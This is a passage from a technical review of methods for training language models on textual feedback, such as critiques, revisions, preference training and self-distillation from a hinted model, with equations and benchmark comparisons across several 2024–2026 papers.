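After training with the critic, the learner gained almost nothing from having the critic at test time. Xi and colleagues take this as a sign that training has distilled the critic into the learner. It could also mean that the learner had caught up with the critic, which stayed fixed during training. When the learner answered five times and took a majority vote, the critic still added 2.7 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH.

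The 11-point advantage over plain self-training comes partly from extra computation, since the version with the critic makes additional attempts at the problems the learner failed. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers stopped giving hard problems a larger share of the computation. Still, one of the better uses for a hint that is removed before training is to produce solutions to problems the learner almost never solves. This use requires a reliable way to check the final answer, which is rarely available for honesty or harmlessness.

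### Keeping the feedback in the context

ALT (alignment with textual feedback), which *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) introduces, needs no revision at all. It fine-tunes the learner on its original answer with the feedback f in the input:

loss = −log π(y0 | x, f).

In the coat example, the learner is trained to write the $60.50 solution after "treats the percentage as dollars" and the $66 solution after "correct". At test time there is no answer to comment on yet, so the user prepends the feedback they want the answer to receive. For example, they add "Nontoxic" to the prompt to get less toxic text. The learner then generates new answers with such feedback in the prompt, receives feedback on them, and is trained again.

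*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo et al., 2025) calls a model of this kind a feedback-conditional policy. Training starts with a fixed collection of answers and feedback, then continues on new answers as the model produces them. The idea comes from image generation, where models trained on mixed captions can handle prompts that combine descriptions in new ways. A language model trained on many mixed reviews might likewise be able to write an answer that deserves only praise.

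Bayes' rule shows what perfect training of this kind would achieve on a question in the training set:

π_new(y | x, f) = π(y | x) · P(f | x, y) / P(f | x).

Suppose the learner answers the coat problem correctly 20% of the time, and the critic writes "correct" after 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Asking for a "correct" answer then succeeds with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. If the learner is right only 1% of the time, the probability is only about 15% with the same critic, because most of the training answers marked "correct" are then wrong. If the learner never writes $66, asking for a "correct" answer doesn't help, because it only reweights answers the learner already produces, whereas a hinted revision can contain a new one.

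Keeping the feedback in the input preserves all its detail, but it also trains the model to obey feedback. In ALT's data, the answer always fits the feedback if the critic is right, and the model never sees false feedback that it should ignore. A model trained on toxic answers labelled "toxic" also learns to write them, and anyone who can put that label in the prompt may get one. Tayal and colleagues describe a related format in which the input includes a critique of a first answer and the model writes the revision. This trains the model to change its answer whenever it receives a critique. An obvious precaution would be to add false critiques for which the correct response is to leave the answer unchanged.

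Jin, Mehri and colleagues compared several training formats using about 1,000 records in which human annotators criticised and rewrote an answer. One model learned to write only the revision. Another learned to write a first answer, a critique and then a revision, and human judges preferred it to the revision-only model in 64.0% of comparisons, counting ties as half. A third model, trained to write the first answer and the revision without the critique, did slightly worse than the full format, scoring 46.0% against it. The comparison provides little evidence about learning to answer well the first time, because the winning model writes three texts at test time and the judges see only the last.

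Conditioning on feedback suits qualities that someone can name in advance, such as politeness or length, but it is a poor fit for factual errors, because nobody knows which mistake to warn against until the model has written its answer.

### Pairing the revision with the first answer

Preference training, which the TAISCORE project used, restores the contrast that plain fine-tuning discards. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the weights in the direction

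β · s · [ ∇log π(y1 | x) − ∇log π(y0 | x) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and s is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the learner comes to favour y1. Wherever the two answers open with the same words, the two gradients are equal and cancel.

Suppose both coat answers begin "The coat costs $80 and the discount is 25%." That sentence's contributions to the DPO update cancel, so the update depends only on the text from the point where one answer subtracts 25 and the other subtracts 20. The tax step comes later and cancels only partly, because it follows different numbers in the two answers. A revision that changes as little as possible therefore gives DPO some information about where the error is, even though the loss has no term for the error's location.

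Now suppose the revision also restates the problem, adds headings and checks the result, so that it has 100 tokens and the first answer has 20. Almost nothing cancels between the two answers' log-probabilities. DPO sums these over tokens, so raising each token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 1.0 to the total for the long answer but would add only 0.2 for a short one. The learner can therefore lower the loss by becoming more likely to write long, formatted answers, without learning anything about percentages. Across a dataset, the errors vary from pair to pair, but if the revisions are usually longer, length is the most consistent difference between the preferred and rejected texts.

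Annotators can change more than the critique asks for, even when told not to. Jin, Mehri and colleagues told theirs to change only what the critique mentioned. In the example they print, the question is why hydrogen peroxide comes in coloured bottles, and the answer says that light and heat spoil it. The critique asks for more about proper storage. The rewritten answer explains the bottles, but it also adds that people use the chemical as a disinfectant and bleach, and it grows from 29 words to 85. Training on these two answers as a preference pair would reward a model for explaining the bottles, but also for writing nearly three times as much.

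A trainer can discard pairs with very different lengths, or ask the learner to keep every sentence that the hint doesn't criticise. The trainer can also use a failed revision as the rejected answer, instead of the first answer. Both texts then come from prompts that contained a hint, so their styles are more likely to match. In all these cases, the DPO training data doesn't include the reason for the change. DPO suits tasks where a judge can tell which of two answers is better but can't give a reliable score, and it works best when the revisions are small.

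### Training a separate corrector

Aligner leaves the answering model as it is and trains a second model to rewrite its answers. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, collected answers from several open models, and had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise them according to principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Answers that already met the principles stayed unchanged. The corrector μ reads a question and an answer and learns to write the revised answer directly, so there is no critique at any stage. Its loss is

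loss = −log μ(y1 | x, y0).

The justification is a bound on the performance of the two models together. Their combined probability of producing y1, written π′(y1 | x), adds up every first answer from which the corrector might reach it. It is therefore at least as large as the contribution of the one first answer in the dataset, which gives

−log π′(y1 | x) ≤ −log μ(y1 | x, y0) − log π(y0 | x).

Only the first term on the right depends on the corrector. Training the corrector can lower this term without access to the answering model's weights, so the same corrector can work with many models.

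A corrector that rewrites everything would damage good answers, so Ji and colleagues first train theirs to copy answers unchanged and only then to correct them. This improved the final results. Their 7-billion-parameter corrector raised helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% across eleven answering models and two sets of safety-related questions. The paper's abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, which matches the average for two other tests, on empathetic dialogue and dialogue summaries. The gains vary widely, and on one set of harmful questions, Llama2-70B-Chat's answers became 4.1% more harmless but 6.6% less helpful.

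The honesty results were weaker. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the average gain was 4.0%. Alpaca-7B, a weak model, gained 11.8%, while GPT-4 lost 1.2%. A small corrector can probably improve the tone or safety of a stronger model's answer more easily than it can find a false statement there.

Without a critique, a person can compare the two answers but has no written explanation of the corrector's changes. The method also adds a second model call to every answer. It makes the most sense for a closed model, or when the rules for acceptable answers change too often to retrain a large model each time.

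A corrector can also supply training data for the answering model. Ji and colleagues trained new correctors on three rounds of existing preference data, used them to rewrite answers from Alpaca2-7B, and trained that model on the resulting preference pairs. This made the model safer and more helpful, whereas training it directly on the original preference data made it more helpful but left its answers unsafe. Ji and colleagues suggest that the new pairs work better because they resemble what the model currently writes.

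### Adding revisions to reinforcement learning

If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the learner gets no gradient from that question. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) addresses this by adding revisions to the group. For a Qwen2.5-7B model already trained with reinforcement learning, step-by-step critiques led to valid revisions 36.47% of the time, compared with 2.09% for critiques that only marked the solution as incorrect and 1.98% when the correct answer was added.

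*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which the learner samples seven answers to a question. If all seven are wrong, a critic comments on each and the learner answers again in a new conversation. One of these revisions, a correct one if there is any, becomes the eighth member of the group. If the revision is correct, the mean reward is 0.125, so the revision has an advantage of 0.875 and each original answer has an advantage of −0.125. If every revision is also wrong, all the advantages are still zero.

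Some tokens in the revision may be very improbable for the learner without the critique. Critique-GRPO multiplies the advantage at each token of the revision by

p / (p + 0.1),

where p is the token's probability under the learner. This factor takes the place of the usual importance ratio, which compares a token's current probability with its probability when the learner sampled it. If the gradient passes through the factor, as it does through that ratio, the resulting weight on ∇log p is 0.1 · p / (p + 0.1)².

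| Probability p without the critique | Factor p / (p + 0.1) | Weight on ∇log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The update concentrates on tokens to which the learner gives a low but not tiny probability. In the coat example, "20" had a probability of 0.20 without the hint and would get nearly the largest possible weight. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets very little weight, which prevents a large change to the learner but also slows its learning from the most unfamiliar steps.

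An October 2026 comparison casts doubt on how well this works. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* trained two small Qwen3 models three times each and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43% | 34.07% |
| Critique-GRPO | 14.23% | 31.85% |
| GRPO | 21.06% | 45.38% |

Both models scored worse on all six benchmarks after training with Critique-GRPO than before it, while ordinary GRPO improved their scores. The differences are several times the spread between runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and competing methods often get less tuning in such comparisons, though they report following the official implementation.

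The hints may be part of the problem, because in this comparison they ended with the reference answer and the reward depended only on whether the revision's answer was correct. A revision that copied the answer after faulty reasoning would get the same advantage of 0.875 as a sound one. The researchers saw a similar effect in their own method, where replacing the critique and answer with the answer alone lowered average accuracy from 54.57% to 48.67%. They think the learner was learning to state answers instead of the reasoning behind them. Nobody has checked whether the same thing went wrong with Critique-GRPO.

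Even with a good hint, the whole revision gets a single advantage, as in plain GRPO. Adding revisions is most useful for questions the learner nearly always fails, provided the trainer can check more than the final answer or keep that answer out of the hint. A comparison run with plain GRPO would show whether the revisions help.

### Teaching the learner to write the critique

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train the learner to critique its own answer and then revise it, rather than trying to make the critique unnecessary. They started from the observation that two reasoning models were bad at reviewing a finished answer, although both readily wrote remarks such as "wait" while solving a problem. When prompted for a critique, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave an informative one in 0% of cases and the 32B version in 8.5%.

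The training data came from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. One of these models solved a problem, was told whether its answer was correct, and then wrote a critique of its solution. If the answer was wrong, it also wrote a revision, and the researchers kept the example only if the revision was correct. The full set, which also included ordinary solutions, had 1,730 examples. The learner trained to write a full solution from the question, and to write a critique followed by a revision from the question and a summary of an earlier solution. Some critiques approved a correct answer, so the learner also practised leaving correct answers unchanged.

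At test time the learner answers, criticises its answer and revises, until it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit. The limit was three rounds for the 7B model and one for the 32B model. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 66.4%. On the 2025 AIME, the 32B model's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 68.6%. (The paper's text calls this an improvement of 18.2%, but its own results give 14.2 points.)

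The accuracy of the first answer, before any critique, shows how much the training improved the learner itself. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B model's first answers were right 57.3% of the time, about the same as after fine-tuning on the same problems without critiques (57.1%), so its gain came from revising. The 32B model's first answers were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% after the critique-free training. On GPQA, the 7B model's first answers were right 33.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% after the critique-free training. Guessing would also score about 24%, so this gain may come partly from answering in the required format.

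With this method, the trainer doesn't have to remove the hint and no second model is needed at test time, but the answers are longer. On the 2024 AIME, three rounds of critique increased the 7B model's output from about 13,500 tokens per problem to 24,900. The learner also has to judge its own work, so its critiques are again limited where it lacks the relevant knowledge.

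## Training on the probabilities of the hinted model

Training on a revision uses only the tokens the learner sampled after receiving the hint. Self-distillation uses the hint's effect on the probability of every token and does not require a revision.

### From the loss to a per-token advantage

A user asks whether 91 is prime, and the learner answers "91 is prime". The critic's hint is that the answer never tested division by 7. With c for the hint and h for the part of the answer before a given position, the loss is

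loss = Σ KL( π(· | x, h) ‖ π(· | x, c, h) ),

summed over all positions. The trainer treats the hinted probabilities as constants when computing the gradient. Otherwise the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore hints, since that makes the two distributions equal too.

At one position, let p(i) be the probability of token i without the hint and q(i) its probability with the hint. The gradient of the divergence is

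∇ Σ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) ) = Σ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) ) · ∇log p(i) + Σ ∇p(i).

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so the update is

Σ p(i) · s(i) · ∇log p(i), where s(i) = log( q(i) / p(i) ).

Here s(i) is the token signal, which takes the place of the advantage in a reinforcement-learning update. GRPO applies a single advantage only to the tokens the learner generated, whereas self-distillation assigns a separate advantage to every candidate token at every position.

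The table shows invented probabilities for the position after "91 is". The last column gives the direction in which the update moves the score behind each probability, calculated as p(i) times the difference between s(i) and the average signal of −0.62. This calculation treats all the other tokens as one.

| Next token | Without the hint | With the hint | Token signal | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
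| prime | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.46 |
| divisible | 0.10 | 0.50 | +1.61 | +0.22 |
| other | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.23 |

The update clearly lowers "prime". It raises "divisible" no more than the other tokens, even though its signal is ten times as strong, because the update multiplies each signal by the learner's own probability. The learner is therefore slower to pick up what to write than what to avoid.

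### Scoring an answer after the feedback

Hübotter and colleagues call their version of this procedure self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In their programming experiments, the hinted model reads the question, the errors from failed tests and, if another of the learner's attempts succeeded, that attempt as a sample solution. These experiments therefore don't test hints from a critic, but SDPO can also use them. *MulFeRL* runs SDPO as a baseline with critiques from GPT-4o and no revision.

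The hinted model doesn't get the original answer in its prompt and only scores that answer's tokens. When the researchers also put the answer in the prompt and let the hinted model write a new one, the new answer gave the same test output as the original 30.0% of the time, instead of 10.1%. The trained learner's accuracy was then 44.5% instead of 48.3%. This agrees with Kara and Ersoy's observation that quoted mistakes tend to recur. Because the prompt leaves out the answer, the hint comes before any of the answer's text, so a hint that states its point ("91 may be divisible by 7") probably works better here than one that only refers back to an earlier step.

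Plain self-distillation is unstable because every update to the learner also changes the hinted model, which shares its weights. Its best accuracy was 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. A copy of the learner frozen at the start worked better as the hinted model (48.8%), as did a slowly moving average of the learner's weights (49.3%). Hübotter and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. To save memory, they compared only the learner's 100 most likely tokens individually at each position and grouped the rest together.

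The main test used Qwen3-8B on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench. The last column shows the average score on instruction-following, chat and general-knowledge tasks, which were not part of the training.

| Training | LiveCodeBench | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the hinted model's correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4% |

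The third and fourth rows compare training on revised text with training on probabilities fairly directly. SDPO scored six points higher and lost less on the other tasks. It also needed half as many generated answers, because the hinted model only scores text. Training and testing apparently used the same 131 problems, with feedback from half of the tests and the score from all of them, so the figures don't measure performance on new problems. On science questions, where the researchers did hold out a test set, SDPO also beat GRPO in most comparisons, but not in biology.

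The method could outperform GRPO because its feedback is richer or because it gives each token a separate advantage. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers averaged the signals for all tokens in an answer into a single number. This version still beat GRPO, but by less than the full method did, so both factors contribute.

The hinted model learns along with the learner, so its initial accuracy doesn't limit the learner's. By the end of training, the learner was more accurate without feedback than the hinted model had been with feedback at the start. But a small model may not be able to use the feedback well enough to begin this process. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better on the smallest Qwen3 models. Mixing the two methods' advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's, helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt the 8B model.

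### Using revisions that the learner wrote with a hint

Song and colleagues also call one of their methods self-distillation, but they have the learner write a revision and reward it. Their difficulty is that the revision, y1, comes from a model that has read the first answer and the hint, whereas the aim is to improve the model that sees only x. Statistics has a standard correction for this kind of mismatch, the importance weight:

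W = π(y1 | x) / π(y1 | x, y0, c).

If R is the reward for a revision, the average of W · R over many revisions equals the learner's average reward without a hint. Multiplying each revision's update by W therefore gives an unbiased gradient for first answers.

In practice, the weight W is very noisy because it is a product of one ratio per token. For a 200-token revision, W is about 0.002 if every ratio is 0.97 and about 369 if every ratio is 1.03, so a few revisions dominate the update. The correction also works against the purpose of the hint. The unbiased gradient is, on average, the same as that of ordinary reinforcement learning on first answers, so a revision that the learner would almost never have written alone gets almost no weight, however good it is.

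Song and colleagues left the weight out. Their update is

A · ∇log π(y1 | x),

where A is the advantage of the revision. This no longer maximises first-answer accuracy exactly, but on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500 it trained more steadily and reached higher accuracy than two variants that kept the weight and capped its size.

The choice of baseline causes a second problem. GRPO would compare each revision with the mean reward of all the revisions. If hints make revisions right 95% of the time, all eight in a group are right in about 66% of groups, and every advantage is then zero. The learner gets no signal just when the hints work best. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward of the first answers:

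A = R(y1) − mean of R(y0).

If eight revisions are right and only one of eight first answers is right, each revision now has an advantage of 0.875. The training signal weakens only as the learner's first answers become right. In the same experiments, this baseline worked better than the mean of the revisions, and both worked better than fine-tuning on correct revisions alone, where the model learns nothing from the failures.

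Their other method, feedback modelling, makes no use of the revision's probabilities. It adds a term to the usual reinforcement-learning loss that trains the learner to predict the critique itself:

loss = −log π(c | x, y0).

Feedback modelling trains the learner to predict critiques such as "you never tested division by 7". This doesn't directly teach it to write "divisible", but the argument is that the two tasks share the network's internal representations. If only one answer in a thousand succeeds, the learner can improve these representations little from rewards, while every failed answer comes with a critique to predict. Feedback modelling did better than self-distillation on most of the puzzles and mathematics. After training on one set of mathematics problems, for instance, the learner scored 63.6% on MATH500 with feedback modelling, 59.8% with self-distillation and 55.8% with GRPO.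 Self-distillation did better on creative writing. The closeness of the two methods' results suggests that matching a hinted model isn't the only way a learner can benefit from a critique.

### Training the hinted model as well

A fixed hinted model becomes less useful as the learner absorbs its corrections, because the two sets of probabilities grow alike. To keep them apart, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, also train the hinted model to make better use of feedback. For a whole answer y, they define

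r = β · log( q(y | x, c) / π(y | x) ),

where q is the hinted model. This is β times the sum of the token signals over the answer. A hinted model that reads feedback well should have a high r for right answers and a low r for wrong ones. The training step lowers

−log σ(r − δ) for each right answer and −log σ(δ − r) for each wrong one,

where δ is the midpoint between the average r of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. DPO wouldn't fit here, since it compares two answers to the same prompt and each answer has its own feedback. After one such step, the learner takes five steps of ordinary self-distillation towards the improved hinted model. Both are the same network, with and without the feedback in its context.

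The table shows average accuracy on science questions in four subjects. The feedback was another, successful attempt by the learner. For the row that combines GRPO and SDPO, Li and colleagues added the two losses.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.81% | 73.11% | 65.71% |
| SDPO | 66.34% | 74.44% | 66.07% |
| GRPO and SDPO together | 66.63% | 73.50% | 69.14% |
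| Variational policy distillation | 74.34% | 77.15% | 70.80% |

The third row matters because variational policy distillation uses the right-or-wrong reward as well as the feedback. Its lead over that row suggests that using the reward to train the hinted model works better than adding it to the learner's loss. But on Qwen3-1.7B, the lead depends heavily on how often the hinted model is trained. With one hinted-model step per learner step, the average fell to 70.21%, and with one per ten learner steps it fell to 69.27%, about the same as GRPO.

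When Li and colleagues replaced the sample solutions with the model's critiques of its own failed answers, variational policy distillation reached 72.01% on Qwen3-1.7B and 78.14% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.53% and 74.87% for SDPO. Critiques worked roughly as well as correct solutions, and they are available even when every attempt at a question has failed.

On LiveCodeBench, GRPO scored 45.61%, SDPO 47.33% and variational policy distillation 49.62%. Hübotter and colleagues had found SDPO almost eight points ahead of GRPO with the same model and benchmark. Here the gap is under two points, mainly because GRPO scored higher than in their experiment, so the size of SDPO's advantage seems to depend a good deal on how well GRPO is tuned.

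Li and colleagues also looked for cases where the approach fails. On a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, SDPO's accuracy fell to nearly zero. They suspect that such a model can't interpret the feedback in its prompt. Training with SDPO also collapsed on hard mathematics problems. Training the hinted model delayed both collapses but didn't prevent them, and GRPO gave the best result in both cases.

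### Whether a better hinted model makes a better learner

Self-distillation can make the learner worse even when the hinted model earns a higher reward on average. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove that a small step that lowers the KL divergence used above can have this effect. This divergence, with the learner first, is usually called reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't guarantee improvement either.

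Their counterexample has three possible answers. The table illustrates it with invented numbers. The last two columns give the change in each probability per unit of step size, for a small step.

| Answer | Reward | Learner | Hinted model | Reverse-KL step | Cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | +0.09 | +0.48 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.51 | −0.68 |
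| Bad | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.42 | +0.20 |

The hinted model's average reward is 0.55 and the learner's is 0.41. The reverse-KL step changes each probability by p(i) · (s(i) − s̄), where s̄ is the average signal. The step lowers the probability of the mediocre answer, which the learner gives far too often. Because the formula multiplies by p(i) and the learner almost never gives the excellent answer, most of that probability goes to the bad one. The learner's average reward therefore falls at a rate of 0.16.

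Agrawal and colleagues propose the forward cross-entropy instead:

loss = −Σ q(i) · log p(i).

Its step changes each probability by q(i) − p(i), which moves the probabilities straight toward those of the hinted model. The reward rises at a rate of 0.14, the difference between the two average rewards. For "91 is", a plain gradient step on this loss would change the scores by −0.45, +0.40 and +0.05, so "divisible" would get nearly all of the increase.

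The theorem covers only a single small step. If the learner can match the hinted model exactly, both losses reach their minimum there, so a learner that gets worse at first may still end up better. The guarantee for cross-entropy also assumes an idealised form of gradient descent, holds the earlier text of the answer fixed, and requires that the hint improve the model on average. A false hint can break this last condition, and then moving the learner directly toward the hinted model does not help.

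Another weakness of SDPO is that it compares the two distributions at each position and takes the preceding text as given. If the learner's first sentence commits it to a method that can't work, but the disagreement with the hinted model appears only ten lines later, SDPO doesn't penalize the first sentence. Agrawal and colleagues add a term that carries later disagreement back to earlier tokens. In a two-step example, the average reward stays at 1/3 without this term and reaches 2/5 with it.

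Their method, DistIL, combines the two changes. On Qwen3-8B it averaged 76.1% on science questions after five hours of training, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench it reached 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. It also helped on 738 mathematics problems chosen to be extremely hard, on which GRPO left the model unchanged. These comparisons don't show how much changing the loss contributed, since DistIL also adds the term for early decisions. The feedback consisted of sample solutions, test results and reference solutions, so none of the experiments used a critic's hints.

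### Keeping only what the hint changed

If the hinted model and the learner have different weights, their predictions also differ in ways unrelated to the hint, such as phrasing and formatting, and training the learner to match the hinted model copies these differences too. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* avoids this by comparing the hinted model's predictions with and without the hint and applying only the difference to the learner.

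The obvious measure of the change is the difference in log-probability, but it exaggerates small movements among unlikely tokens. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gives 0.69, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 gives only 0.41. The paper instead divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction. With a and b for the teacher's probability before and after the feedback,

d = (b − a) / (1 − a) for an increase, and d = (b − a) / a for a decrease.

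The first rise now scores 0.01 and the second 0.33. If the teacher's probabilities for "91 is" are those in the table, the scores are −0.75 for "prime", +0.44 for "divisible" and +0.07 for the rest. The learner's target is its own distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(β · d) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Where the feedback changes nothing, the target equals the learner's own distribution and so provides no training signal.

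The method also trains on some text written by the hinted model, because if the learner always gets a fact wrong, its own answers provide no supervision on how to continue after the correct fact. In one test, the best mixture was 96 answers from the learner and 32 from the hinted model.

These experiments are closer than most to this report's procedure, because a separate judge model wrote verbal feedback for every method. The table gives some of the results.

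| Task | Before training | SDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling 20 fictional facts from training | 2.8% | 61.0% | 98.3% |
| Robot planning that follows behavioural criteria | 57.3% | 73.7% | 82.1% |
| Chemistry questions | 31.9% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| Biology questions | 22.1% | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Using unfamiliar tools | 47.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |

On the fictional facts, only the judge had the information, so the learner acquired it entirely through the judge's written feedback, which a less informed teacher interpreted. This result is impressive, but the method would work equally well for teaching false facts. The planning task is the closest to an alignment goal, since no program can check its criteria. It is also the researchers' internal benchmark, which makes the result harder to compare with others. The scores average three checkpoints from a single training run, so their error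 margins don't cover differences between runs.

Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, address the same problem with two hinted models. One reads a correct solution and the other an incorrect one, and training moves the learner towards the first and away from the second. Changes in behaviour that come from reading any solution, correct or not, largely cancel out. This may avoid the effect that Shrestha and Tessier found, where a solution to the wrong problem improved the learner more than a solution to the right one did.

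### When the teacher follows the learner's mistake

Self-distillation and related methods assume that the model providing the probabilities can correctly continue whatever the learner has written. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2026, tests this assumption in ordinary distillation, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the learner. The researchers cut the learner's answers at eight points, from the beginning to about seven eighths of the way through, and had the teacher finish the answer 16 times from each point. They call the share of correct completions the teacher's recoverability.

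On correct answers, recoverability never fell below 0.93. On wrong answers to problems that the teacher could usually solve from scratch, it fell from 0.82 at the beginning to 0.29 at the last cut. By then, 35% of the teacher's endings reached the same wrong answer as the learner, up from 1%. The teacher's probabilities at such points favour continuing the mistake, so matching them teaches the learner little about correcting it. The researchers estimate that about a third of all training tokens are at points where the teacher would succeed less than a fifth of the time.

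The same teacher could still point out the mistakes. When asked to list the errors in the unfinished answers without seeing the reference answer, it gave lists in which 73% to 81% of the items were valid, whether recoverability was high or low. Qwen3-8B judged validity using the reference answer, and it also accepted items that only repeated an earlier error or followed from one, which makes a high share easier to reach in answers that have gone badly wrong. The figure also doesn't measure how many errors the teacher missed. Still, the contrast is clear, because the teacher continued an error in half of its failures but could name errors about as reliably when recoverability was low as when it was high.

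The researchers' method, CriticOPD, uses the second ability to repair the first:

1. The learner answers a question. If the answer is right, training proceeds as in ordinary distillation.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher acts as critic. It reads the reference answer and the learner's numbered paragraphs, and for each error it quotes the sentence and gives a short fix. This list and the reference answer form the hint.
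3. The trainer keeps the learner's text up to the end of the paragraph with the last error and discards the rest.
4. The learner reads the hint and writes a new ending.
5. The teacher scores the new ending with the hint in its context, and the learner trains towards those probabilities without the hint.

With h for the kept text and whatever part of the new ending comes before a given position, the loss is

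loss = Σ KL( π(· | x, h) ‖ π_T(· | x, h, c) ),

summed over the new ending only, where π_T is the teacher. The kept text still contains the errors. The learner therefore practises recovering from its own mistakes, and gets no direct training in avoiding them.

The update is a biased estimate of this loss's gradient. The loss is defined over endings that the learner writes without the hint, but the learner wrote these with it. Song and colleagues faced the same mismatch, and CriticOPD also leaves it uncorrected. In the example of 91, the learner would write "divisible" in half of its hinted endings but only a tenth of its unhinted ones, so the token would appear in training five times as often as it should. Since the teacher gives the token a high probability, this bias probably speeds up learning here, but it doesn't help when the hint is wrong.

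To check that the hint changes the teacher's preferences, the researchers compared pairs of short continuations from 132 cuts, one that corrected the error and one that continued it. The correcting text's advantage was 0.24 per token higher than the continuing text's without the hint, and 1.47 higher with it. The teacher's recoverability three quarters of the way through also rose, from 0.14 on the original endings to 0.67 on the rewritten ones. But the hint includes the reference answer, so the teacher could have reached a correct result just by stating it. The learner's results are better evidence because it had no hint. It finished the rewritten endings correctly 16% of the time, up from 3% on the originals.

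### What CriticOPD's critique contributes

The comparison in which Critique-GRPO lowered accuracy also covered CriticOPD and several other methods. The table again gives averages over the six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43% | 34.07% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 23.83% | 46.74% |
| Ordinary distillation on the learner's answers | 34.80% | 50.08% |
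| The same, with the reference answer shown to the teacher | 36.62% | 51.01% |
| RelayOPD, in which the teacher takes over part of the answer | 38.10% | 53.68% |
| CriticOPD | 38.86% | 54.65% |

CriticOPD scored over four points higher than ordinary distillation for both learners, far more than the spread between runs. It beat RelayOPD by less than one point. For the larger learner, CriticOPD improved most over ordinary distillation on competition problems, with a gain of 7.36 points on the 2025 AIME, and gained only 0.66 points on Minerva Math. On tasks outside mathematics, its average was almost the same as ordinary distillation's.

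Another experiment varied the text the learner reads before writing the new ending. It used one run of Qwen3-1.7B per condition, so differences of about half a point may be noise.

| Hint | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and reference answer | 54.57% |
| Critique only | 53.72% |
| Generic feedback | 53.11% |
| Reference answer only | 48.67% |

The content of the critique seems to add only about a point, while cutting the model's answer short and writing a new ending accounts for more of the improvement. The score fell by 5.90 points with the reference answer alone, but by only 1.46 when generic feedback replaced both the answer and the critique (third row), so most of the 5.90-point drop must be damage from giving the reference answer by itself. Removing only the reference answer lowered the score by 0.85 points. The critic presumably still decided where to cut in every condition,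 so this test doesn't measure that part of its contribution.

Two other changes to the version without the reference answer lowered accuracy. It fell by 1.19 points when the teacher scored the new ending without the hint, and by 0.66 points when the teacher itself wrote the ending. The first result supports the central idea of self-distillation, that a model should have the hint in its input when it assigns the probabilities.

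The researchers also tested whether the learner had become better at recovering from errors. They had the trained learners continue from the beginnings of answers that the untrained learner had written to olympiad problems. CriticOPD's learner did no better than the learner trained by ordinary distillation when the beginning was correct. Its success rate from wrong beginnings was 2.3 percentage points higher on average, and about 4 points higher near the end. This is the expected pattern, though the effect is small. CriticOPD also makes answers longer, which explains part but not all of its gain.

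### When probabilities are worth the trouble

Matching a hinted model requires access to its token probabilities, and the learner normally has to share its vocabulary. This rules out most closed models as teachers, but they can still be critics, because a critic only has to supply text. A trainer can also estimate the forward cross-entropy from text that the hinted model writes, so DistIL could in principle use a closed model or even a person as the teacher. This would lose part of the advantage that matching probabilities has over training on revised text, because a sampled token carries less information than a full set of probabilities.

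The methods need different amounts of computation. SDPO adds one pass over an existing answer, which is much faster than generating a revision. Li and colleagues' runs took 30% to 55% longer when they also trained the hinted model. CriticOPD needs an extra critique and a new ending for every wrong answer, but it reportedly used 0.42 times the total computation of ordinary distillation because it reached its best checkpoint earlier. That saving may not be general, because with the smaller learner both methods reached their selected checkpoint at the same step.

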